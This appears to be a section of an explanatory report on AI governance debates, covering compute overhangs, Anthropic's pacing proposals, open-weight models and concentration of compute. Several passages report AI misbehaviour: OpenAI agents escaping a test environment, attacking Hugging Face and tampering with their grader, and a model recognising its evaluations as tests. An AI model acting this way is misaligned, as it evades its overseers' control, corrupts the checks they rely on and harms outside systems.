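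An elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to direct the armed forces. But "all lawful uses" rules out only what the law already prohibits, and the law may not cover what AI makes possible, such as analysing millions of people's records at once. Congress could ban mass surveillance and autonomous killing whichever company supplies the AI, so that neither Hegseth nor Amodei would have to decide for the whole country.

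## Why have AI companies argued that careful developers should move fast?

Aschenbrenner would put the most powerful AI under government direction, but the leading AI companies have mostly argued for building it themselves. They say powerful AI is coming whatever any single company does, so people who take its risks seriously should be at the forefront of its development, where they can influence both the technology and the rules for it.

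OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most closely associated with this argument, do not call themselves accelerationists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's course "a middle way" because he thinks building AI too fast would be reckless. But these companies' actions affect the pace of AI far more than anything accelerationists write. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model costs, and OpenAI and Anthropic set the pace. If a company trains the best model it can, it speeds up progress just as much whether it dislikes haste or welcomes it.

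### Starting early to avoid a jump

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained his company's reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and for the takeoff, the step from the first AGI to much more powerful successors, to be slow. Researchers could then learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and society would have time to adapt.

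Altman thought an early start would make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning existing hardware that developers are not yet using for AI. If the available hardware doubled every year, developers who trained a new model each year would use twice as much compute each time. If they instead waited five years before training another, that model could use 32 times as much compute as their last, and they would have no chance to learn from the four models they had skipped.

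The argument depends on hardware continuing to accumulate during a pause. AI companies buy most advanced AI chips, so if they stopped training larger models, manufacturers would probably make fewer chips. Governments could also limit the chips, as Buterin proposes, or make developers return to full speed in stages.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists some related arguments for speed. One is that fast progress now might force slower progress later. Another is that safety research works best just before the dangerous system exists, so researchers should get close to that point quickly and do most of their work there. The second argument also supports slowing down once they are close.

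### Does buying chips reduce the overhang?

Lovely points out in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that Altman's plans for chips are hard to reconcile with the overhang argument. Someone who feared a sudden jump in compute would have reason to want fewer chips, or at least no more than the market would produce anyway. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman hoped to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

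Altman could reply that chips in constant use are not an overhang. That would justify training steadily on existing hardware, but not ordering more. If AI became good enough at research, a data centre that now serves customers could be used to run thousands of AI researchers. The company would then have a large overhang, even though its chips had never been idle.

There was an overhang when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Second Thoughts, factories were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to designs for AI. But the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, doubling roughly every five months. Most of that growth came from new investment attracted by the success of AI companies, so starting early used up some spare capacity but led to the construction of far more capacity.

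OpenAI's releases were not very gradual. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and released GPT-4 in March. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares Altman's essay to an imagined ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Altman did write that the leading developers might one day need to agree to limit how fast the compute used to create new models grew, but he didn't say when.

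### Anthropic's race to the top

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says its founders believed that the risks of AI depend heavily on who builds it. They hoped to reduce the danger from everyone's AI, not only their own, by starting what he calls a race to the top. Other companies could copy Anthropic's published safety methods, and competition for staff and customers would push them to match its good practices.

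Amodei gives recruitment as an example of a race to the top. When someone turns down other companies because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell those companies why. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that a race to the top means building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

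But he admits that while a leading company has more influence over the others, it also speeds up the whole field. The table shows how these effects could change the risk of a catastrophe. It assumes that the risk is 10% if a careless company leads and 5% if a careful one does, and that a careful company that joins the race has an even chance of leading. It also assumes that extra competition raises both risks by half, and that rivals' risk falls by 30% if they copy the careful company's safeguards.

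| What happens | Risk if a careless company leads | Risk if the careful company leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | 10% | – | 10% |
| It joins, and nobody hurries | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |
| It joins, and everyone hurries | 15% | 7.5% | 11.25% |
| It joins, everyone hurries, and rivals copy its safeguards | 10.5% | 7.5% | 9% |

With these made-up numbers, a careful company that speeds up the race makes the world more dangerous unless its rivals also learn from it. The case for Anthropic therefore depends less on how careful it is than on how much it changes other companies. Amodei's recruitment story is some evidence that it changes them, but he is not a neutral source, and job candidates may influence a company's published policies more than its riskiest decisions.

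Amodei also concedes that a race to the top works to some extent from second place. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. He says Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can race to the top, and that this makes others join both races. He also thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

Competition can weaken safeguards too. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. The podcast also says that testers could not tell whether OpenAI's model Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of its tests as tests, but OpenAI released it anyway.

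### A coalition that would lead and then share

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described the future he hoped for. He imagined millions of AI systems, each cleverer than a Nobel prizewinner, as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought they might do 50 to 100 years of biological research in five to ten years. He also warned against seeing companies as able to remake the world on their own.

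In international politics, he favoured what he called an entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually even its adversaries would find it better to accept the same bargain than to compete.

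This plan puts different people in control as it proceeds, and gives them different reasons to share.

| Stage | Who has control | What would make them share |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the technology | A few companies | Paying customers, competitors and the law |
| Gaining a lead | Democratic governments and the companies that supply them | Voters and courts at home, but nobody abroad |
| Winning over other countries | The coalition, which sets the terms | Its need for allies |
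| After its adversaries give in | The coalition | Earlier treaties, or goodwill |

The coalition would have its strongest reason to share while it still had serious rivals. Once those rivals had given in, it would no longer need to win anyone's support by sharing. Countries that wanted a lasting share would have to secure it before then, perhaps by getting data centres on their own territory or a vote in the coalition.

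A share of the benefits would not give a country any say in how the coalition used AI or when it cut off supplies. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States kept its weapons, but India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes. The coalition might therefore fear that useful AI would also help its rivals, and give less than it had promised.

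Amodei still held much of this view in 2026. The Decoder describes the alliance in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as Cold War logic applied to AI. Amodei likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Like Land, he thinks politics is too slow for technology, but he concludes that governments should act sooner. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which sets out Anthropic's proposals for legislation, argues that it is no longer enough for companies to publish their safety practices.

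### Who can restrain the companies?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei acknowledged that AI companies like his are also among the groups that might use AI to seize power. He noted that they control data centres and frontier models and can influence enormous numbers of users. OpenAI and Anthropic have created unusual legal structures that are supposed to put their missions ahead of profit.

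OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money, limited investors' returns, and kept the company under the control of the non-profit's board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, cited this arrangement in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as a protection against commercial pressure. The board had the legal power to fire him and did so in November 2023, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back within five days.

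OpenAI later planned to take control away from the non-profit, but abandoned this plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October it completed a different restructuring, which removed the limit on returns and made the business a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation have to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

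The Foundation can still appoint and remove all the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. This gives it much more formal power than a 26% shareholder would normally have. But almost the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so they would mostly have been supervising themselves. Like a public fund that owned shares in AI companies, the Foundation would also lose money from delays, because its stake was worth about $130 billion and pays for its charitable work.

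Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, is run by trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees would lose no money from a pause, which answers one objection to OpenAI's structure. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees also act by choosing directors, who may learn of a risky training run only after it has begun.

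Neither structure gives outsiders any control. At best, each lets a few conscientious people restrain a few others. The Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and people who might lose their jobs or be harmed by an accident have no vote.

They also assume that humans will keep steering AI. Axios, citing unnamed sources, has reported that executives outside Anthropic criticise a view common inside the company that people should give some decisions to superintelligent systems. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz discusses this report and says Amodei has replied at length to such accusations. He thinks most AI companies have no plan for keeping control.

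### From a promise to pause to a call for pacing

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. It dropped this pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change to pausing only when well ahead follows from the careful-developer argument, because a careful company that stops alone lets others take the lead. But this policy makes safety depend on the company's position in the race. If two companies are level and both follow it, neither will pause, however dangerous their models become.

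That summer, AI agents caused several serious incidents. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI in July. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents involving its own models.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

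1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, and find ways to verify them.

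The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains that the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised to do the same. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly treats as less than an endorsement of the whole plan.

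Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two would be valuable. This resembles Bostrom's suggestion of moving quickly and pausing near the end. It also lets Amodei defend both his earlier haste and his present caution. But the next model will always be more informative than the current one, so a company can use the same reasoning to put off slowing down again.

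He went further in November, when he proposed legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Anthropic has not obviously slowed down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee, reports this finding and some doubts about it: Anthropic redacted much of the data, and its spending on compute was growing even faster than its models were improving. Mowshowitz adds that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect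 their trade secrets.

Nobody has yet worked out how to measure the pace of AI development. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means, so supporters and opponents argue about different things. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. If perplexity falls from 8 to 6, the model has gone from being as unsure as someone choosing evenly among eight words to as unsure as someone choosing evenly among six. But OpenAI's figures cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, and a company could keep perplexity steady there while making its models much better at hacking or research in later stages.

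### Slower now, faster later?

Some people support pacing AI development because they want it to go fast. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), the writer Venkatesh Rao adapts a military saying to express this idea: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". He published the piece ten days after Amodei's essay.

Slower development would finish sooner only if it prevented more delay than it added. Suppose extra safety work adds two months to a project, and an accident would stop the project for six. The extra work then saves time on average only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than about 33 percentage points. Accidents do cause delays. OpenAI paused some training after its incident in July, though those pauses lasted weeks. An accident that turned the public against AI, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power in some countries, could delay it for decades.

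This case for pacing appeals to people who are unmoved by Amodei's warnings. It also gives them a reason to stop pacing as soon as it takes more time than it saves, even if the public would not accept the remaining risk.

### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Rapid progress is expensive for the companies that lead it. Suppose two of them each spend $20 billion a year on training, mainly to keep up with each other. If they agreed to halve this, each would save $10 billion without losing customers to the other. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that the real attraction of pacing is that leading companies could cut their investment without fear of being overtaken. It adds that expensive rules would keep out newcomers.

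Ben Thompson, a technology business analyst, takes a milder view in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026). He believes that concern about safety motivates Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but says pacing AI development would also solve problems that rapid improvement has created for the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower race.

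The effect of a slowdown on competition depends on who has to slow down. If a newcomer is 12 months behind and everyone must halve their speed, it will need two years instead of one to reach today's frontier, and the leader will still be ahead. If only the leader must halve its speed, the newcomer will catch up in two years. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which sounds closer to the first arrangement. Accepting limits that bind the largest developers most would be a stronger sign of good faith.

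American competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree among themselves to slow or pause development. In one proposed arrangement, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, others pause similar models, and all resume once they meet a safety threshold. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that courts might treat agreements to slow development as deals between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Kannegieter explains that a court that considered a joint pause an output restriction would find it illegal without weighing its benefits. A less binding agreement carries less legal risk, but it also makes it easier for one company to carry on.

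Amodei asks for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. The American Conservative compares this to the National Recovery Administration, under which American industries coordinated prices and output during the Great Depression. A waiver that covered only safety would be much narrower, though the pace of progress is both a safety matter and the main thing AI companies compete on. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but still want talks on AI safety to go ahead.

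Embedded evaluators do not solve this problem by themselves. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) responds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter because governments can punish a bank that ignores them, whereas METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop it from training a model. If Congress set the limits and empowered a regulator to enforce them, the evaluators' findings would have consequences. The companies would also have less need for a waiver, because they would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with competitors.

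## Do competition and open models spread control in practice?

Anyone who opposes both regulation and a slowdown has to rely on something else to keep AI companies in check. Andreessen relies on competition, which he says prevents monopolies, and Verdon adds open models that anyone can copy. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to test these claims, and the results differ for models, hardware, access to the best systems and the sites that distribute models.

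### The case for publishing weights

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. If a few companies controlled those assistants, they would influence what everybody read. He told Lex Fridman in 2024 that he considered this a much bigger danger than the others people associate with AI. His remedy, which resembles a free press, is to keep the underlying models open so that people can build assistants for many languages, cultures and political opinions.

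Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a more commercial case in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (2024). He compared AI to operating systems, where the open system Linux overtook closed versions of Unix. He argued that a business that runs its own copy of a model can adapt it and keep its data private, and that no supplier can suddenly change the terms. He openly acknowledged that Meta had its own interest, because Apple's rules had limited what it could build for phones and he did not want Meta to depend on another company's AI in the same way.

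In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, argues against licensing frontier models, as some researchers had suggested. He says nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a pen or a computer. A regulator that insisted on such a guarantee would therefore have to limit the public to a restricted service, while people inside the companies could still study and retrain the full model and use it to build the next one faster. As their advantage grew, Howard argues, others would try to steal the weights or work their way into the companies and agencies that held them.

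Howard would instead regulate the uses of AI, through liability and through safety checks on systems connected to sensitive equipment such as DNA printers. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* also warns that licensing would strengthen AI companies' position in policy debates. It favours development and testing of advanced models by academics, companies and charities alike, though it accepts that open models need guardrails.

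The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 undermines one part of Howard's argument, that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do no harm until somebody uses them. Developers use models when they test them, and the OpenAI agents that carried out the attack had escaped from a test. Rules that begin only when a product goes on sale would have come too late to prevent it.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

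Meta has changed its position on openness several times. According to Fortune (2024), executives who wanted to publish Llama 2 in 2023 thought this could help Meta catch up with its rivals, while others asked how it could ever charge for something it had given away. Two years later, Zuckerberg took a more cautious position, citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). In April 2026 Meta kept its new Muse Spark model closed, though Quartz reported that the company hoped to open later versions.

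Zuckerberg returned to openness in August with an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want different things, so safety must come from many people and businesses whose AI agents compete and check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He told Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss.

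Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that his essay treats safety as a question of who has power rather than whether people can control the systems. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which wants a pause, similarly argued in Fortune (2026) that rival agents protect people only if each one serves its owner. The agents in the July attack worked together instead, but they all came from OpenAI, so the incident does not show how competing companies' agents would behave.

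Zuckerberg's argument about misuse also depends on the state having considerably more superintelligence than each person, which is more inequality than his slogans about superintelligence for everyone suggest. He expects the police and the army to stop criminals because they will have more compute and sometimes better models. He also wants companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it can repair critical systems before the public release.

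### What if a release was a mistake?

Nobody can take back published weights, so a company that finds a dangerous fault in an open model can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it. Howard concedes that an open model can never offer the same safety guarantees as a closed one, even if both had the same training, because users can retrain the open model for any purpose.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers should not publish a model whose risks are extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, "at least not initially". They look for other ways to share such models, such as letting selected researchers study a model for several months before the developer decides whether to publish it.

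In his answer on biological weapons, Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and says that if harmful cases begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could then stop publishing new models, but it could not withdraw the ones that had caused the harm.

Open models can also help defenders. Zuckerberg says Hugging Face used widely available ones to repair its systems after the attack. The danger of publishing a model also depends on what people can already download. If a Chinese open model has the same abilities, an American company prevents very little by keeping its own model closed. So the objection applies mainly to the first open model with a dangerous ability, and much less to later ones with the same ability.

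### Who leads, and for how long?

The evidence for competition is strongest for models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one capability index. By its count, the lead passed from one company to another 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. No company built a lead that others could not close, which counts against the fear that the first to pull ahead would win permanently.

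But two companies could produce 17 changes of leader by repeatedly overtaking each other. The count shows that the lead is insecure, but it does not measure how many companies can compete for it. Only about five have been able to pay for a cutting-edge model. The index also cannot include models that companies are still using privately.

Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the leading models by about four months, near the short end of the *Singapore Consensus*'s range of 3 to 12 months. Customers have benefited from the competition. TechCentral.ie reported that advanced and cheaper open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot led American companies to cut prices.

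Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 and called it the most capable American open-weight model. According to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), the model scored 76.4 on one coding benchmark in Meta's own tests, against 85 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but outperformed Kimi K3 at choosing and using software tools. Developers of open models therefore compete across national borders, but most are large companies.

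### What a four-month lag costs

Suppose the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months. If the leader can now do tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, a follower four months behind can do eight-hour tasks. A year later, the leader will manage 128 hours and the follower 64. The follower's tasks will still be half as long as the leader's, but the gap will have grown from eight hours to 64.

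In general, the follower's task length is 2^(−L/D) times the leader's, where L is the lag and D is the doubling time, both in months. The table shows this ratio as a percentage.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 82% | 71% | 50% |
| 4 months | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 30% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

If AI speeds up its own development, a constant four-month lag can become a much larger disadvantage. Secrecy also adds to the lag, because if a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, a follower four months behind its public models is six months behind the company. When the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a six-month lag means the follower's models can complete tasks only 35% as long as the leader's. These figures assume that open models trail by as much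 on long tasks as on general tests, but the lag on long tasks may be larger or smaller.

Many users would never notice the lag. An accountant whose longest task takes six hours can use either model in the first example, and the open one may be cheaper. The lag matters when being first brings a lasting advantage. If a hacker can find a flaw four months before the defenders can, the hacker may have stolen everything by the time they fix it. A laboratory with better AI researchers can use them to extend its lead.

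A short lag also gives society less time to prepare. If a closed model becomes able to break into hospital computers in January, criminals might have an open model that can do it in May. A longer lag would give hospitals more time to repair their systems, but would also leave the closed model's owner with an unmatched ability for longer. People who want open models to spread power and people who want time for defence therefore want opposite changes to the lag.

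In his essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and uses this to oppose rules that would delay American releases by a month. If he is right, people who rely on open models are at a serious disadvantage, because they are four months behind.

### Who owns the computers?

Ownership of compute is much more concentrated. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. The total includes some non-AI spending, such as some of Amazon's warehouses, but few other organisations could spend even a tenth as much. Howard argued in 2023 that limits on compute were unenforceable because volunteers could train models together on gaming computers. If such training worked well for frontier models, these companies would have less reason to build such large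 data centres.

The available market shares are about a year old. Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of cloud infrastructure spending at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI compute. Competing model developers often depend on the same suppliers. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent computing capacity to it.

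Muse Spark Open is an example of how far published weights can reduce this dependence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token, or piece of text. At one byte per parameter, it needs 816 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which have about 1,024 gigabytes between them. If people ran the model on their own computers, no company could read their files or cut off the service.

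Speed is the limitation, because at one byte per parameter the computers must read about 42 gigabytes for each token. Each can read 1,200 gigabytes a second, so one user would get at most about 29 tokens a second if the machines took turns, or 57 if they shared the work perfectly. That is enough for a conversation or a few agents, but a company with a data centre can run thousands of copies. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* similarly says that using open models on a large scale can take considerable computing resources and expertise.

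Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that open models would fail to spread power if the best closed models keep or widen their lead, or if people need capital to use or profit from the open ones. The evidence on the first condition is mixed, but the second already holds for anyone who wants to run AI on a large scale. Vincent, Prewitt and Li recommend that writers, researchers and other people who produce information bargain collectively over its use, which would give them some power without requiring them to own a data centre.

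Meta's own plans for access follow the same logic. It promises a free service for billions of people, but those who want more compute will bid for it in an auction. Zuckerberg says this will direct capacity to whatever people find most valuable. An auction measures value by what people will pay, so a bank suing a customer could buy far more thinking time for its superintelligent lawyer than the customer could, giving the bank an advantage if longer thinking helps.

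Zuckerberg sees a more extreme danger if AI learns to improve itself. He imagines a system that gets 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. A laboratory with that system and 1.5% of the world's compute would have the equivalent of 150 units of compute, against 98.5 for everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough data centres to compete and devote most of them to people's own goals. This relies on the owners of the largest data centres keeping that commitment, although he begins his essay by warning against trusting benevolent power.

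### Who may use the best models?

A developer can release an excellent open model and keep a better one closed. According to Arab 48, Meta offers its more powerful Muse Wonder models only through its own services. This lets Meta monitor their use and change the terms.

Other companies restrict their strongest systems more tightly. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full ability to find and exploit security flaws, and the public version refuses advanced requests of this kind. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon that month with restricted initial access, according to 9to5Google. These limits mean that the companies choose which defenders get the best tools, and a small hospital is unlikely to be among the first. The limits may still be sensible, and initial restrictions often end within weeks.

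Restrictions can also slow the followers. Developers can catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Zuckerberg wants the law to protect this practice because he thinks American open models cannot lead without it. If a company releases its best model late or to only a few customers, outsiders have fewer answers to train on, and the four-month lag could grow.

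In a June 2026 post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Howard suggests that the laboratory with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. He says the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition". It might still advance, because a close rival could combine the best model with its own ideas and overtake the leader. The leader would have little reason to agree to the rule, which would probably narrow the gap between companies. That is closer to what Howard wants than a halt at the frontier, since he adds that he does not favour slowing down at all.

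### Who distributes open models?

People also need somewhere to find and download open models, and many use Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open. In October Meta was still using the site to distribute Muse Spark Open, which also runs on chips from Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel.

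Nvidia has good reason to keep its promise for now, because more open models mean more customers for its chips. But ownership would let it favour models that run best on those chips, by ranking them higher in searches or making them easier to install. Users could move to another site, where copies of the weights would work just as well, but they would find it harder to move the discussions, software links and habits that make a site more useful than a list of files.

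The alternatives are not very independent either. Meta lists four places to download Muse Spark Open: Hugging Face and services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. People who don't want to run the model themselves have more choice, because seven other companies offer access over the internet. A publicly funded archive of open models would be fairly cheap and would protect access if Nvidia decided to restrict it. It would be gentler than the mandatory diffusion Buterin discusses, because nobody would have to publish anything they wanted to keep secret.

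### Rivalry, use and ownership

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) found in *Open (For Business)* that companies use "open" in confusing ways, often more as marketing than as a technical description. Muse Spark Open's licence, for example, has limited commercial terms that let many developers, but not all, use it for free. Promises to "spread control" are just as vague, because they could mean competition among suppliers, wide use or shared ownership.

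Android shows that open code and competition can leave control concentrated. The core of Google's phone software is open source, dozens of manufacturers compete to sell phones that use it, and billions of people own one. Yet in 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly because it required manufacturers who wanted its app store to install its search engine and browser too. Google could give away the core and keep its power because it owned the services that made the phones attractive. Linux is a more encouraging precedent, but developing it doesn't usually require a multibillion-dollar data centre, as developing advanced AI can.

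| Layer | What has spread | Who still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The lead moves between companies, and open models follow within months | Each developer decides whether to publish its next model |
| Compute | Individuals can run some large models at home | A few companies own most of the capacity for large-scale use |
| Access | Billions of people can use capable AI cheaply | Developers choose who gets the strongest functions |
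| Distribution | Several sites offer the same weights | Chip and cloud companies own or are buying the main ones |

Fast competition has therefore spread the use of AI much more than its ownership. Although this is very useful to a business choosing a supplier or a dissident who needs a private assistant, it gives neither of them a say in what developers build next. Meta has promised that its board's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and check that each model meets them, but Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect those directors.

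There is little public data on how companies divide their compute between customers and their own research, or on which unreleased models they already use. This information would matter most if AI began to improve itself, because a company could lose its lead on every public test while one of its unreleased models was overtaking its competitors' models.

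## How have these positions divided AI developers?

Journalists often describe the disputes among AI developers as a war between ideological tribes. The Spanish technology site Xataka compares AI to a car speeding towards a bend in fog. In this comparison, rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer thinking, warn of a cliff round the bend, effective altruists pay for the brakes, and accelerationists think the cliff is imaginary. Brühl's *Wie KI-Bremser und Beschleuniger sich bekämpfen* also sets effective altruism against accelerationism. Some of the main disputes since 2023 fit this description, but others were mostly about honesty, money or which government should make the rules.

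### The call for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Altman had written a month earlier that developers might at some point need independent review before training future systems. The signatories quoted him and said that point had come.

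More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk also signed, although he had incorporated his AI company, xAI, that month. People who sign such a letter may be worried about how fast AI is advancing in general, or only about how fast their competitors are advancing.

Not all of the letter's critics wanted rapid development. Yann LeCun and the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that a pause would hold back useful work. Altman said the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues thought it distracted people from the harm companies were already doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

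In May, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of the three leading laboratories, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Weeks earlier, they had continued development despite the call for a pause. They publicly accepted the danger but disagreed with the pause's supporters about what to do, and careful developers had an argument for continuing that did not depend on Andreessen or e/acc.

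### Why did OpenAI's board fire Altman?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had removed Altman as chief executive because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within five days. Xataka reports that two directors with links to effective altruism voted to remove him, and attributes his firing to ideas from the three tribes.

Those two directors were Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board had six members, so they also needed the votes of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever had prepared a 52-page memo for the other directors in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He confirmed this in sworn testimony in 2025, and said much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

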